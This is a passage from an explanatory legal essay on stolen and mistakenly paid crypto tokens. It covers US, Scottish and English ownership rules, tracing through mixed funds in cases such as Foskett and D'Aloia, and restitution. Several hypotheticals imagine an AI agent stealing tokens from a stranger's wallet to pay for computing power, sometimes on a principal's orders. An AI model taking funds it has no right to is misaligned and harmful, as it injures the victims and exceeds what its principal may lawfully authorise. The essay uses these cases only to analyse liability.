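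The judges reached this result for different reasons. Lord Briggs treated knowing receipt as a supporting claim that depends on a claim to the property, while Lord Burrows treated it as a wrong against a continuing property right. Gregson and Pilkington (2024) argue in *Byers v Saudi National Bank* that these approaches could lead to different results in later cases. Victims may still have a claim for dishonestly helping a trustee to breach a trust, since that claim does not depend on any surviving interest in the property. RPC's *Supreme Court confirms no knowing receipt claim where equitable interest is destroyed* suggests that the ruling could also apply where an English statute ends the interest. If so, a victim whose tokens pass through a country that protects buyers could lose both the tokens and the knowing receipt claim against a later recipient who knew how they had been taken.

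### Tokens in American law

Tokens do not fit easily into rules about cameras or banknotes. In the United States, Article 12, a new part of the UCC, treats many of them rather like banknotes. It covers "controllable electronic records", which include cryptocurrencies, and applies only where a state has enacted it. New York did so in December 2025, by which time 32 other states and the District of Columbia had enacted it, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Enacts 2022 UCC Amendments Creating New Regime for Digital Assets* (2025). The New York version took effect on 3 June 2026, with a one-year adjustment period according to Herrick's *New York UCC Amendments Now in Effect*.

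Article 12 protects a "qualifying purchaser", meaning someone who obtains control of the token for value, in good faith and without notice of a property claim. Control replaces physical possession. According to The Transactional Lawyer's *Chart Based Summary of UCC Art 12* (2022), a person has control if she can enjoy substantially all the benefit of the token, has the exclusive power to stop others from doing so and to transfer control, and can readily identify herself as the holder of these powers, for example by a cryptographic key.

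A qualifying purchaser takes the token free of property claims, even if the seller stole it. If the thief had taken tokens from Anna instead of a camera, Ben would own them, and so would Carol and David, whatever they knew. *Rights in Controllable Account, Controllable Electronic Record, and Controllable Payment Intangible* (New York State Senate, 2025), the statute, includes the shelter principle and also bars a victim from suing a qualifying purchaser on the basis of a property claim to a different record. This bar matters for systems such as Bitcoin, in which each payment uses up old ledger entries and creates new ones. Without it, a victim might argue that her rights in the old entry carried over to the new one.

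The protection usually covers only the token, not the asset it stands for. If a token stands for a painting, a qualifying purchaser may own the token while somebody else owns the painting. Slides for the Maine Legislature note an exception for certain rights to payment. That exception could cover a stablecoin whose issuer has agreed to pay whoever controls the token.

UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that works to harmonise private law, recommends a similar rule. Dechert's *UNIDROIT adopts Principles On Digital Assets And Private Law* describes it as an "innocent acquirer" rule, under which an innocent recipient who has control takes the asset free of other people's property claims. The principles are guidance for legislatures, so a buyer cannot rely on them in court unless the relevant country has adopted such a rule.

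### Tokens in Scotland and England

In Scotland, a person who takes a digital asset in good faith and for value becomes its owner even if the seller was not, under section 4 of the *Digital Assets (Scotland) Act 2026*, in force since 1 July. The Scottish Parliament had asked the public, in *Digital Assets (Scotland) Bill*, whether favouring the buyer over the actual owner was justified. In March, Bremner (2026) still listed the balance between buyer and owner as a key issue in *Digital Assets (Scotland) Bill*.

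England has no equivalent. The only operative section of the *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, provides that a thing can be the object of property rights even if it is neither a "thing in possession", such as a camera, nor a "thing in action", such as a debt. The Act does not settle who owns a token that has been stolen and sold. The victim still owns it if courts apply the nemo dat rule, but an honest buyer owns it if they extend the exception for money. An honest buyer could therefore become the owner under Scots law but not under English law.

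*Ping Fai Yuen v Fun Yung Li & Anor* (Cotter, 2026) was the first English judgment to test conversion after the Act. A husband claimed that his estranged wife had stolen 2,323 bitcoin, worth between £160 million and £180 million. He alleged that she secretly recorded him to learn his seed phrase, 24 words that let anyone recreate the wallet on another device. She denied involvement. The bitcoin left his address on 2 August 2023, and since that December it has sat at 71 addresses visible on the public ledger. In March 2026 the judge struck out the claim in conversion.

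The husband's lawyers argued that once Parliament had recognised bitcoin as property, denying it the full protection of tort law was illogical. Courts in the United States, Canada and New Zealand had already extended conversion to intangible things. Cotter considered himself bound by *OBG v Allan* (2007), in which the House of Lords confined conversion to tangible goods. It did so partly because conversion imposes liability on people who acted honestly. Cotter left open whether courts might develop a new tort resembling conversion.

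Cotter still allowed the husband to add claims for unjust enrichment and for the return of the bitcoin as his property, and refused to strike out the request for a declaration of ownership. He also thought the husband very likely to win on the facts. Ruling out conversion may matter more to an innocent buyer who has already resold stolen tokens, because conversion would have made that buyer liable for their value. The alternative Cotter discussed comes from *Armstrong v Winnington* (2012), but the company held liable in that case for dealing in stolen emissions permits had at least suspected the theft.

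Academics disagree about how the law should develop. Liu (2025), in *The Legal Nature of Digital Assets*, would leave conversion unchanged and create two new remedies, one for intentional or reckless interference with a digital asset and another for recovering control of it. Sheehan, in *Theft and 'Quasi-Conversion' of Crypto-Assets*, compares a blockchain with a company's share register, which outsiders can generally trust as a record of ownership. He would let outsiders trust the blockchain too, and have the wrongdoer compensate the victim, though this is of little use to the victim if nobody can find the wrongdoer. In mid-2026, *Poulton v Conrad*, a case on whether bitcoin is property and whether conversion applies to it, was awaiting hearings in the High Court of Australia.

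### How time cures a bad title

Even if a buyer gets no title at first, the owner's claim may expire. In England the owner of stolen goods has six years to sue. The six years start only when somebody first buys the goods in good faith, so a thief cannot defeat the claim just by keeping them. If Ben bought Anna's stolen camera in good faith in 2027, her title would end in 2033, whoever had the camera by then.

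New York law favors owners more. The limitation period is three years, but against a good-faith buyer it starts only when the owner demands the thing and the buyer refuses, so a buyer can lose a painting after having it for decades. A court may still reject the claim if the owner delayed unreasonably and the delay harmed the buyer. In New Jersey, the period generally starts when the owner discovered, or with reasonable effort should have discovered, who had the thing.

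Under the doctrine of adverse possession, someone who occupies land openly and without permission for long enough can become its owner. Openness matters because it gives the existing owner a chance to object. The owner of a painting has little such chance if it hangs in somebody else's bedroom. Possession of a token is only partly open, since anyone can see the address that holds it but often nobody can tell whose address it is. It is unclear whether the English six-year rule can end a victim's title to tokens, because the rule refers to the conversion of goods and Cotter has held that bitcoin cannot be converted.

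The usual reasons for time limits are that evidence decays and that people come to rely on what they have. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron made a more ambitious argument in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992), which concerns land taken from indigenous peoples. He held that a change in circumstances can make an unjustly acquired holding just. In his example, several groups on a savanna each have a waterhole, and one group unjustly forces its way into another's while its own is still full. When a drought then dries up every waterhole but the one it invaded, the group becomes entitled to share that water, because anyone would be.

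In this example, the drought entitles the invaders to a share of the waterhole, and one can accept that without accepting that the passage of time itself creates rights. They are not entitled to the whole waterhole, and they still owe something for the years when they had no such need. If supersession went further, it would reward wrongdoers for holding out until circumstances changed. The argument does little to help someone holding tokens stolen last year, since no comparable change in circumstances has occurred. The usual case for time limits is also weaker for tokens, because a ledger preserves the record of each transfer indefinitely. But the ledger does not preserve the emails and memories that would show whether the owner consented, and honest buyers still come to rely on what they bought.

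### Checks before accepting a token

Suppose a stranger offers an agent 50 tokens at $40 each when exchanges are paying $100. The agent could run these checks in order.

1. It establishes what is for sale and which law applies. These are plain tokens with no painting or debt attached. Article 12 looks first to any jurisdiction that the token or its system specifies. If none of its rules produces an answer, District of Columbia law applies, as CryptoSlate's *UCC Article 12 Controllable Electronic Records Amendments* (2026) explains.

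2. It compares the seller and the tokens' past addresses with sanctions lists. This comes early because honesty is no defence. Cioffi, Levy and DeVito (2025), in *Keep your assets clean*, warn that people who receive blocked property may face US penalties without any bad intent, and that the authorities may freeze the assets even if the recipient reports them. The agent should therefore screen the tokens before they arrive. It finds no match.

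3. It reads the tokens' history for reported thefts and mixers. The tokens left a mixer two days ago. Working out which of them are stolen may require the tracing rules for mixed funds, but the agent already has a reason for caution.

4. It looks for an earlier good-faith purchaser, whose title would shelter later buyers. Since leaving the mixer, the tokens have passed through four wallets in an hour, with no sign that anyone paid for them. The agent cannot rely on shelter.

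5. It asks how the seller got the tokens and why they are cheap. A discount can be innocent, for instance if the tokens carry resale restrictions or hardly anyone trades them. This seller says he needs cash today. But he could get nearly $100 for each token on an exchange within minutes, so his answer does not explain the price.

6. If the earlier checks had gone well, it would pay only as control passed to it, and keep a record of what it had found.

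The agent should refuse at the fifth step, or refer the offer to its principal. If it buys, the victim will argue that the agent's findings gave the principal notice. Whether that argument succeeds depends on whose knowledge counts when software buys. Even a buyer with good title against the victim may face a forfeiture claim from the government. Cioffi and colleagues cite a 2024 preliminary forfeiture order against the operator of the mixer Bitcoin Fog, which covered lawfully obtained funds that had passed through the scheme. Third parties can ask the court to recognise their interest, but this takes time and money.

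Running all six checks on a five-cent payment would cost more than the payment is worth. An agent could automate the sanctions and theft searches and save the questions for large or oddly priced offers. Skipping the checks on this offer would not help the principal much, because an unexplained 60% discount from a stranger is a reason to suspect theft even without them.

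## Tracing stolen value through mixed funds

The 50 tokens the stranger offered had passed through a mixer, so some may be stolen and others clean. The ledger shows how many tokens entered and left each wallet, but not which of the incoming tokens went out again. Courts faced the same problem with bank accounts two centuries ago. They now have several rules for it, and on the same facts the victim may get nothing under one rule and nearly half of what is left under another.

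### What tracing does

If the thief swaps Anna's camera for a bicycle, she can follow the camera or trace its value into the bicycle. This distinction comes from a speech by the English judge Lord Millett, and Farnhill (2024) adopted it in *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown*, a case about a stablecoin fraud. Millett said that tracing is "neither a claim nor a remedy". It identifies what now represents the victim's property, but it doesn't establish that she has a right to that thing, and a good-faith purchaser may still defeat her claim.

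Millett gave his speech in *Foskett v McKeown* (Browne-Wilkinson, Steyn and colleagues, 2000), in which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided who owned the payout from a life insurance policy. Some 220 people had paid about £2.6 million for plots of land in the Algarve, on terms that kept their money in trust until they received the land. Nobody developed the land, and the money disappeared. A Mr Murphy, who controlled the development companies with an associate, had used £20,440 of it to pay the fourth and fifth annual premiums on his own life insurance. He had paid the first two himself, and the parties disputed the source of the third. He killed himself in 1991, and the insurer paid out just over £1 million, nine-tenths of it for his three children.

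The land buyers claimed at least 40% of the payout, because their money had paid two of the five premiums. The children, who had done nothing wrong either, argued that the buyers should get nothing, or at most the £20,440 with interest. By three to two, the Lords gave the buyers a proportionate share. At 40%, that was about £400,000, nearly twenty times what Murphy took from them. Lord Browne-Wilkinson first meant to rule the other way, but changed his mind after reading Millett's draft. He emphasised that the buyers were claiming property they owned, so the court had no discretion over whether to recognise their share.

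Lord Steyn and Lord Hope dissented because the earlier premiums had already bought enough cover to last until Murphy's death, so the insurer would have paid the same sum if he had never used the buyers' money. The majority thought it was enough that Murphy had paid for part of the policy with the stolen money, whether or not it increased the payout.

When a wrongdoer uses stolen money to pay part of the price of an asset, the victim can choose between a share of the asset and a charge over it (a lien), which secures repayment of the amount he took. Suppose a dishonest principal buys prepaid computing credit with 40 stolen tokens and 35 of his own. If the credit doubles in value to 150 tokens, a share is better for the victim, because 40/75 of 150 is 80. If it falls to 45, a share would be worth only 24, but a charge entitles her to the full 40 before the principal gets anything. She loses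 this choice if the other 35 tokens came from a second victim. Millett held that innocent contributors must share in proportion, since neither has a better claim.

### Rules for dividing a mixed fund

A court starts with a dated list of deposits and withdrawals and must decide whose money each withdrawal used. English law has three established methods for disputes between innocent contributors.

The *first in, first out* method comes from *Clayton's Case* (1816), which followed the failure of a bank. The court treats each withdrawal as coming from the earliest deposit that has not yet been used up, then from the next. The result can be harsh, because one contributor may lose everything while the next loses nothing. Courts tolerate this because the rule does not favour anyone in advance, but they readily depart from it when it would be unfair or impractical.

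Under *proportional sharing*, the court ignores the order in which money went in and out, adds up what each person put in, and divides what is left in the same proportions. This method costs little to apply, and English judges have often chosen it when many people are victims of the same misfortune. Its weakness is that people have to share losses that happened before their own money arrived.

Under the *rolling charge*, the court recalculates everyone's share at each withdrawal. If a contributor has *s* in a balance of *B* and someone withdraws *w*, her share becomes *s*(1 − *w*/*B*). A deposit adds only to the share of the person who made it, so nobody bears a loss that happened before they contributed. The drawback is that somebody has to go through every transaction. As Farnhill recounts, a judge dealing with a failed charitable trust noted in 2014 that English courts had considered this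 method several times but never used it.

The rules are different if one of the contributors is the wrongdoer. In *Re Hallett's Estate* (1880), the court presumed that someone who mixes stolen money with his own spends his own first. He is entitled to spend only his own money, and he cannot gain by claiming that he spent someone else's. If the victim has *v* in the account before a withdrawal and the balance afterwards is *B*, her share becomes the smaller of *v* and *B*.

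Later deposits do not raise her share. Lawyers call this cap the lowest intermediate balance. Toulson (2015), in *The Federal Republic of Brazil v Durant International Corporation*, explains it with *Roscoe v Winder* (1915). The buyer of a business had collected £455 that he owed to the seller and paid it into his own bank account. He spent the account down to £25, paid in money from an unrelated source, and died with £358 in it. The seller could trace only £25, because the buyer had spent the rest of its money before he paid in the new money.

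The presumption in *Hallett* would help a wrongdoer who made a good investment and then wasted the rest, since he could say that he had invested his own money. *Re Oatway* (1903) prevents this. A trustee had bought shares with money from a mixed account and then spent the remainder, and the court allowed the beneficiaries to claim the shares. English judges have disagreed about whether a victim can also claim the asset bought when the account still holds enough to repay her.

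### Working the example

In the running example, an agent receives 40 stolen tokens in its wallet and then 60 others. It spends 75 on computing power and later earns 30, which leaves 55 in the wallet.

- Under first in, first out, the 40 stolen tokens are at the front of the queue. The 75 spent consist of all 40 of them and 35 of the others. Nothing of the victim's remains in the wallet.
- Under the rolling charge, the victim has 40% of the balance when the agent spends 75, so 30 of her tokens go into the computing power and 10 remain. The 30 earned tokens do not change her share.
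- If the wrongdoer spends his own money first, the 75 consist of his 60 and 15 of hers. The other 25 tokens in the wallet are hers, and the cap keeps her share at 25 when the balance rises to 55.
- If she claims the purchase instead, she attributes all 40 of her tokens to the computing power and none to the wallet.

| Method | Stolen tokens in the 75 spent on computing power | Victim's share of the final 55 |
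|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 40 (53%) | 0 |
| Rolling charge | 30 (40%) | 10 |
| Wrongdoer spends his own money first | 15 (20%) | 25 |
| Victim claims the purchase | 40 (53%) | 0 |

Simple proportional sharing does not assign the 75 to anyone. If a court counted whoever is entitled to the earned 30 as a third contributor, the victim would get 40/130 of the final balance, or about 16.9 tokens. The victim would get more than under the rolling charge because the third contributor would share a loss that occurred before the 30 arrived.

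Tokens spent on computing credit are worth something to the victim only if the agent has not used all the credit. If the agent has used none, claiming the purchase gives her more than half of the credit. If the agent has already used it up running its programs, she will prefer the 25 tokens in the wallet.

First in, first out is also very sensitive to the order of deposits. If the 60 other tokens had arrived just before the stolen 40, they would have been treated as leaving first, and the victim would have had 25 tokens in the final balance instead of none. The rolling charge gives her 10 in either order.

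Which row applies depends on who owned the other 60 tokens. If they came from a second victim, the court will use one of the methods for innocent contributors. If they belonged to a principal who sent the agent out to steal, the court will presume that he spent his own money first. The case is harder if the principal owned the 60 tokens but did not know what her agent was doing. If she counts as innocent, the victim gets 10 tokens under the rolling charge, but if a court attributes the agent's conduct to her, the victim could get 25. Whose knowledge counts can therefore affect the size of a claim as well as whether there is one.

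### When the purchase comes before the theft

Suppose instead that the agent rents the computing power on credit on Monday, steals tokens on Thursday, and uses them to pay the bill on Friday. On the traditional view, the victim cannot trace her tokens into the computing power, because the agent had it before the theft and the tokens only paid off a debt. The lowest intermediate balance rule follows from the same logic, as Toulson explains, because money that has already left an account cannot be the source of what comes later.

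*Durant* tested this logic. Paulo Maluf, a former mayor of São Paulo, had taken bribes over a road-building contract. Between 9 January and 6 February 1998, thirteen bribe payments totalling about $10.5 million went into a New York account that his son controlled. Six payments totalling $13.12 million went from that account to Durant, a company the family controlled, which passed money on to a subsidiary. The last payment to Durant was on 23 January, before the final three bribe payments reached the New York account. Two of the payments to Durant were also larger than the bribe money available at the time. The companies argued that the city could therefore trace only $7.7 million.

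The case came from Jersey, where the companies banked, so the final appeal went to the Privy Council in London, which allowed the city to trace the full $10.5 million. A claimant can trace backwards if she shows that the loss of her money and the acquisition of the asset were coordinated parts of one transaction. Without this rule, a launderer could defeat her claim by arranging for each account to pay out shortly before it received the money.

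Toulson illustrated the point with a Canadian case. A lender had approved a loan to a couple but not yet paid it out, so the couple bought cattle with bank credit and repaid the bank when the loan arrived. The court treated the lender's money as having bought the cattle, because everyone had planned from the beginning that the loan would pay for them.

The Privy Council rejected a broader theory, proposed by the law professor Lionel Smith, that money used to pay a debt can always be traced into whatever the debt bought. If a trustee on the verge of bankruptcy uses trust money to pay an ordinary personal debt, it is hard to see why the trust's beneficiaries should come ahead of his other creditors. Matthew Conaglen, another law professor, would prefer no backward tracing, because unsecured creditors are already in a weak position. If courts do allow it, he suggests limiting it by the trustee's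 intention, for example to cases where the trustee already meant to misuse trust money when he acquired the asset.

São Paulo had unusually good evidence of coordination because the companies had said in their own court documents that the payments into and out of the New York account belonged together, as commission on a legitimate deal. HSF Kramer's *Privy Council confirms availability of backward tracing* (2015) adds that the decision is persuasive in English courts but does not bind them.

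An AI agent's log could provide similar evidence. If the log for Monday contains a plan to pay for the computing power from a stranger's wallet, the rental and the theft look like parts of one scheme. If the agent started looking for money only when the bill arrived, the stolen money paid an existing debt, and the victim probably cannot trace it into the computing power.

### Poison, haircut and first in, first out

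Software that searches blockchains for stolen coins has to divide mixed funds too, often without knowing any contributor's identity. Anderson, Shumailov and Ahmed, in *Making Bitcoin Legal*, illustrate the choices with a transaction whose inputs are three stolen bitcoin followed by seven good ones.

- *Poison* marks all ten as stolen.
- *Haircut* marks each of the ten as 30% stolen.
- First in, first out marks the first three to come out as stolen and the other seven as clean.

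Poison is more useful as a warning than as a guide to ownership, because it counts ten coins as stolen when only three were, and the total grows each time those coins mix with others. Haircut works like the rolling charge, in that each payment carries its proportion of the taint. The total stays at three but is spread more and more thinly. First in, first out also keeps the total at three, but concentrates it in fewer places. Programmers could not easily add the rule that a wrongdoer spends his own money first, because a list of addresses does not show which contributor is the wrongdoer.

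Anderson's Cambridge team applied the haircut and first-in, first-out methods to Bitcoin's history, starting from 132 publicly reported thefts and other crimes, and then repeated the test with 56. The results below are for two hacks, a 2012 theft of 46,653 bitcoin from the hosting company Linode and a 2014 theft from Flexcoin, which called itself a bitcoin bank.

| Theft | Test | Addresses tainted under haircut | Addresses tainted under first in, first out |
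|---|---|---|---|
| Linode | First | 2,694,051 (almost 5%) | 371,544 (0.67%) |
| Linode | Second | 16,855,619 (93%) | 245,120 (1.35%) |
| Flexcoin | First | 1,429,794 | 18,208 |
| Flexcoin | Second | 10,421,112 (57%) | 15,265 |

In their conference slides, Anderson and colleagues give the second Linode figure for first in, first out as 254,120, or 1.3%. The paper's figure fits the percentages better, so two digits are probably swapped in the slides.

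First in, first out taints far fewer addresses in both tests, but how many fewer is uncertain. For Linode, the difference is about sevenfold in the first test and almost seventyfold in the second. The percentages imply roughly 55 million addresses in the first test and 18 million in the second, so the team must have counted addresses differently. An address with a millionth of a stolen coin also counts the same as one with thousands of stolen coins. An investigator using haircut could shorten the list considerably by ignoring tiny fractions.

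The list is shorter because the rule assigns each stolen coin to a single place. A different arbitrary order would do the same, so a shorter list doesn't show that the method has found the right coins. In a magazine interview that Farnhill quotes, the law professor Andrew Kull called first in, first out "just a convention", though as good as any other between two innocent people. He added that some judges use proportional tracing or take money from guilty parties first. The Cambridge team switches to poison for coins that have been through a mixer.

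First in, first out has a practical advantage over the other two. It matches each coin that leaves with one that entered, so software can run it in reverse. A buyer can trace a coin on offer back through its history to look for thefts, whereas haircut would give her only a blend of every source.

None of the three methods can trace transfers that aren't recorded on the public ledger. When one customer of an exchange pays another, the exchange often just changes the two balances in its own records, and nothing appears on the blockchain. Nearly all the theft victims who contacted the Cambridge team had kept their bitcoin in wallets run by an exchange or similar service.

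### D'Aloia v Persons Unknown

In 2024 an English court examined a blockchain trace in detail at a full trial. Fabrizio D'Aloia had opened an account in December 2021 with td-finan, a website he believed belonged to the US broker TD Ameritrade. The site was a scam, and he alleged that he lost about £2.5 million in two stablecoins, one of which was USDT, Tether's dollar stablecoin. The trial concerned his claim against Bitkub, a Thai exchange. His expert witness, Robert Moore, said that D'Aloia's money had passed through a chain of fourteen transfers, and that 46,291 of the 999,987 USDT D'Aloia sent on 10 January 2022 had ended up at a Bitkub address.

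The first wallet paid out 920,000 USDT on 21 and 22 January, but the transfer out of it that Moore followed came only on the morning of 17 February. Twelve transfers then took place in under 23 hours, and the money sometimes stayed in a wallet for only seconds. Farnhill heard no honest explanation for this. He accepted that the purpose was to hide the flow of funds and that one controlling mind was behind the twelve transfers.

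On 21 February the last transfer sent 400,000 USDT to an address that Bitkub held for a customer who had declared an income of less than 30,000 baht a month. Five minutes later Bitkub moved the tokens into its hot wallet, a pool it used for trading, and credited her account. She exchanged the USDT for about 13.7 million baht and withdrew almost all of it within three days.

A sweep like this can end a trace. In an earlier case against another exchange, *Piroozzadeh v Persons Unknown* (2023), hundreds of transactions an hour passed through each hot wallet, and the judge thought tracing one customer's USDT through them was close to impossible. D'Aloia's unjust enrichment claim was against the exchange itself, so for that claim he only had to show that his tokens had reached it.

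#### The rulings on USDT

Farnhill held that USDT is property and that a victim can trace it. Most earlier English decisions concerned temporary orders such as freezing injunctions, for which the court only had to find this arguable.

Farnhill also held that D'Aloia could trace through a mixed fund only for claims in equity, such as a claim under a trust. English common law has a separate and stricter set of tracing rules, under which a trace ends once the money mixes with other money. In *Foskett*, Millett and Steyn had seen no good reason to keep two sets of rules, and Millett observed that US law had never had two. But the Lords did not need to settle the point, so Farnhill considered himself bound by an older decision, *Agip v Jackson*. His ruling weakened D'Aloia's claim for unjust enrichment, which depended on the common law rules.

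The judge then considered whether D'Aloia could follow the USDT instead. On one view, a token transfer destroys the old token and creates a new one, so only tracing is possible. On the other, the same token moves to a new holder. Farnhill chose the second view for USDT because Moore had testified that Tether could track each unit even inside a mixture, and Tether's documents seemed to support him. D'Aloia could therefore have followed his USDT in principle, but nobody had obtained the necessary records from Tether.

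Farnhill acknowledged that the evidence on this point was thin, and a court with better evidence may reach a different finding. On Ethereum, one of the main blockchains for USDT, the token's software stores only a balance for each address. Units have no serial numbers, so if 40 stolen units join 60 others, nothing in the software shows which 40 were stolen.

#### Why the expert's method failed

Bitkub argued that an expert may use only proportional sharing, the rolling charge, or first in, first out. Farnhill disagreed and, relying on *Durant*, held that a fraud victim can use another method if it treats all innocent claimants comparably and is supported by proper evidence. Moore's method met neither condition.

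Moore wrote in his report that he had used first in, first out, and cited the Cambridge research in support. He had used a different method, which D'Aloia's solicitors described in a letter less than a week before the trial. He ignored whatever was already in a wallet, later deposits, and outgoing payments of 1,000 USDT or less, and then followed the largest outgoing payment next in time. Elsewhere he had described the last step as finding the payment closest to the amount lost, or the next payment of the same size or more. None of the three versions led to the payment of 326,868 USDT that he had followed out of the first wallet.

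The sixth and seventh transfers show what was wrong. Moore claimed that the 183,000 USDT entering one wallet included 96,022 of D'Aloia's.

| Time | Event in the wallet | USDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before 9:18 am, 17 February | Opening balance | about 781,000 |
| 9:18 am | Payment in, said to include D'Aloia's money | +183,000 |
| 9:52 am | Payment out | −18,731 |
| 10:00 am | Payment in | +5,433 |
| 10:04 am | Payment out | −31,000 |
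| 11:01 am | Payment in from another source | +500,000 |
| 4:58 am, 18 February | Payment out that Moore followed | −400,000 |

Under first in, first out, about 730,000 of the opening balance was still in the wallet before the last payment, so all 400,000 of that payment came from the opening balance and none from D'Aloia. If 96,022 of his USDT did reach this wallet, the rolling charge would put about 25,700 of them in the payment. Moore put the figure at 46,291.

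A more basic problem was that his answer depended on his client. Acting for D'Aloia, he ignored the 500,000 that came in later and attributed the payment to the 183,000. If he had acted for the owner of the 500,000, the same method would have required him to ignore the 183,000 as part of the opening balance and attribute the payment to the 500,000. Two victims could therefore each have used the method to claim the same money.

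Moore had also used two commercial tracing programs, from TRM Labs and Crystal Blockchain, which gave significantly different results, and he did not explain why he preferred one to the other. The amount he traced to Bitkub fell by more than half between his reports, and D'Aloia's claim against another exchange collapsed when Moore's revised trace no longer led there. Anderson and colleagues had found a similar lack of transparency when they bought reports on suspicious coins from commercial checking services. One service returned "scam alert: none" for a main address of the Cryptolocker ransomware, which locked victims' files until they paid.

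When Bitkub's barrister challenged the figures, Moore replied that his first aim had been to identify the people behind the fraud. His method may be reasonable for that purpose, since an investigator can follow the largest payments and discard false leads later. But a court deciding who owns the money has to account for everyone's share, including that of victims who are not part of the case.

#### The attempt to skip the chain

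D'Aloia also argued that the transfers were a sham and that the court should treat them as one direct payment to Bitkub's customer. This argument had succeeded in *Relfo v Varsani* (2014). A company director wrongfully sent £500,000 of his company's money to a Latvian account, and later that day a family he was close to received the equivalent in dollars, less 1.3%, from a Lithuanian account. Nobody could show how the money had moved between the two accounts, but the Court of Appeal treated it as a direct payment.

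Farnhill agreed that D'Aloia's transfers were shams. But *Relfo* involved one payment in and one payment out, whereas td-finan had mixed several victims' money and taken it out through several exchanges. Calling the transfers shams did not show whose money had gone through Bitkub, so D'Aloia still needed a reliable way to divide the mixed money.

The other evidence against Bitkub was strong. The customer had repeatedly exceeded her withdrawal limit, and each time Bitkub's systems should have blocked the account and alerted its staff. Someone had removed the blocks, and Bitkub could not say who or why. The judge found that Bitkub had ignored signs of money laundering and could not rely on any defence that required good faith. He also concluded that its customer had received laundered money from the people behind td-finan. D'Aloia's claim still failed because he could not prove that any of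 that money was his.

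## Unjust enrichment: returning what arrived by mistake

Someone who sends tokens straight to the wrong wallet has an easier task than D'Aloia had, because the ledger shows where the tokens went. The sender usually claims in unjust enrichment and can win even if the recipient did nothing wrong.

Suppose a translation agent charges 20 tokens for a job, and the customer's payment software misplaces a decimal point and sends 200. Although the agent translated the documents properly and asked for the right price, its principal owes the customer 180 tokens.

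### The four questions

Barry (2024), in *Remedies*, a guide for practising lawyers, sets out the questions an English court considers:

1. Did the defendant receive a benefit?
2. Did it come at the claimant's expense?
3. Was the enrichment unjust?
4. Does the defendant have a defence?

The claimant must prove the first three points, and the defendant must prove any defence. Judges treat the questions as headings, and each kind of case has its own detailed rules under them.

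Money is always a benefit, and courts value it at the amount received. Services are harder to value. If a hosting company accidentally gives an agent 100 hours of computing power with a market price of $2 an hour, the starting point is $200. The principal can try to show that the hours were worth less to her, but that argument fails if her agent asked for them or if they saved her a necessary expense. She probably would not owe more than the market price even if the agent used the hours to find a very profitable trading strategy. In a case about planning permission, the House of Lords compared the claimant to a locksmith who makes a key to a safe full of treasure and can claim for his work but not for the treasure.

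To show that an enrichment was "unjust", the claimant needs a recognised reason, such as mistake or duress. A judge's sense of fairness is not enough. With automated payments, it may be hard to say who made the mistake. Nobody at the customer's office was thinking about the payment, so nobody there mistakenly believed the price was 200 tokens. A court would probably allow the claim anyway, since the customer never meant to pay more than the invoice, but it would be using the word "mistake" loosely.

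Civil-law countries, whose legal systems draw on Roman law, usually start by asking whether the transfer had a legal basis. Under section 812 of the German Civil Code, a person who gains something at another's expense without a legal ground must return it. The contract was for 20 tokens, so the other 180 had no legal ground. A German court would not need to find that anyone had made a mistake. However, section 814 bars a claim by someone who paid knowing that they owed nothing.

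The two approaches may also differ on whom the payer can sue. Meier (1999), in *Mistaken Payments in Three-Party Situations*, notes that under English law the payer seems to claim directly from the recipient, whatever dealings either has with anyone else. For example, a bank that overlooks a customer's order to stop a payment can usually recover the money from the recipient. German courts traditionally required the bank to claim from its own customer instead if the recipient had not known about the order. The same question could arise if a user cancels a purchase but her agent's payment provider pays for it anyway.

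Neither approach requires fault. Barry (2024) explains in *Restitution*, a companion guide, that strict liability is acceptable here because the recipient is no worse off after giving back something that should never have been hers. The payer's carelessness is not a defence either. In *Kelly v Solari* (1841), an insurance company paid a widow under a policy that had lapsed because her husband had missed a premium. Its directors had known about the lapse but said they had forgotten. The court held that the company could recover the money if they had forgotten, and ordered a new trial to decide whether they had.

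### Why a mistaken payment has to go back

Lawyers agree that the widow should repay but disagree about why. Georgiou (2021), in *Mistaken Payments, Quasi-contracts, and the ‘Justice’ of Unjust Enrichment*, argues that she and the company tacitly agreed that the payment depended on the money being due. The obvious objection is that the directors never thought of any such condition. Georgiou replies that people hold conditional intentions without thinking about the conditions. Someone who plans an afternoon run would not go if a tiger were loose, although he has never considered that possibility. The condition still applies when the person acts. If a friend falsely tells me that a pool is warm and I jump in, I have not done what I intended.

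A condition that the payer keeps to herself cannot bind anyone else. If I give a friend £100, privately thinking that the gift depends on my students handing in their work on time, I cannot demand it back when they are late. Georgiou therefore requires the payer to state the condition, unless it would be obvious to someone in the recipient's position. The recipient accepts the condition by accepting the money, and has a moral duty to repay it on learning that the condition has failed.

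In the translation example, the invoice made the condition obvious. Acceptance is less straightforward, because the owner of a wallet usually cannot refuse incoming tokens. For Georgiou, someone accepts a transfer if she fails to reject it once she has the chance, so the principal would accept the tokens by keeping them. But his account cannot explain why an innocent recipient of stolen money has to repay the victim, since the two never agreed on anything. He acknowledges that the theory covers only part of what lawyers now call unjust enrichment.

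Georgiou also doubts that the lack of a legal basis for a payment is enough to explain, morally, why the recipient must return it. A good reason for a payment may show that she can keep it, but it does not follow that she must return a payment made for no good reason. He compares that inference to concluding that a dog does not have four legs because it is not a cat.

Economists put less weight on what the parties agreed. Suppose a company's software makes payments of $50 and sends one in every hundred to a stranger. If strangers could keep the money, errors would cost the company an average of 50 cents per payment, and it would be willing to spend up to that much per payment on checks. Yet the errors destroy nothing, because the stranger gains whatever the company loses. If the stranger has to repay and recovering the money costs $2, errors cost the company only 2 cents per payment, and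 most of the checks are no longer worth buying. *The Costs of Mistakes* (Gilboa and Kaplan 2022) defends restitution on this ground. Drivers should bear the cost of their accidents because that makes them take more care, but the same rule would make a payer take too much care to avoid a mistake that harms nobody, so she should be able to undo it.

*The Law of Restitution for Mistaken Payments* (Dharmapala and Garoupa, 2024) models two buyer-seller pairs and treats the risk of paying a stranger by mistake as a tax on trade within each pair. For example, a buyer who expects to gain 30 cents from a purchase will not make it if the risk of error costs her 50 cents. Full restitution removes most of that tax, and in the model it is the best rule when a mistake harms only the payer. An earlier version, *An Economic Analysis of Restitution for Mistaken Payments* (2021), explains that the recipient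 is also harmed if receiving the money and then repaying all of it would leave her worse off than before. In that case, partial restitution is generally better.

The economic account is easier to apply to software because it does not depend on what anyone tacitly intended. However, it explains why the rule is useful better than it explains why this recipient owes something to this payer. It also matters less for very small payments, because nobody will spend $2 to recover five cents, whatever the law is.

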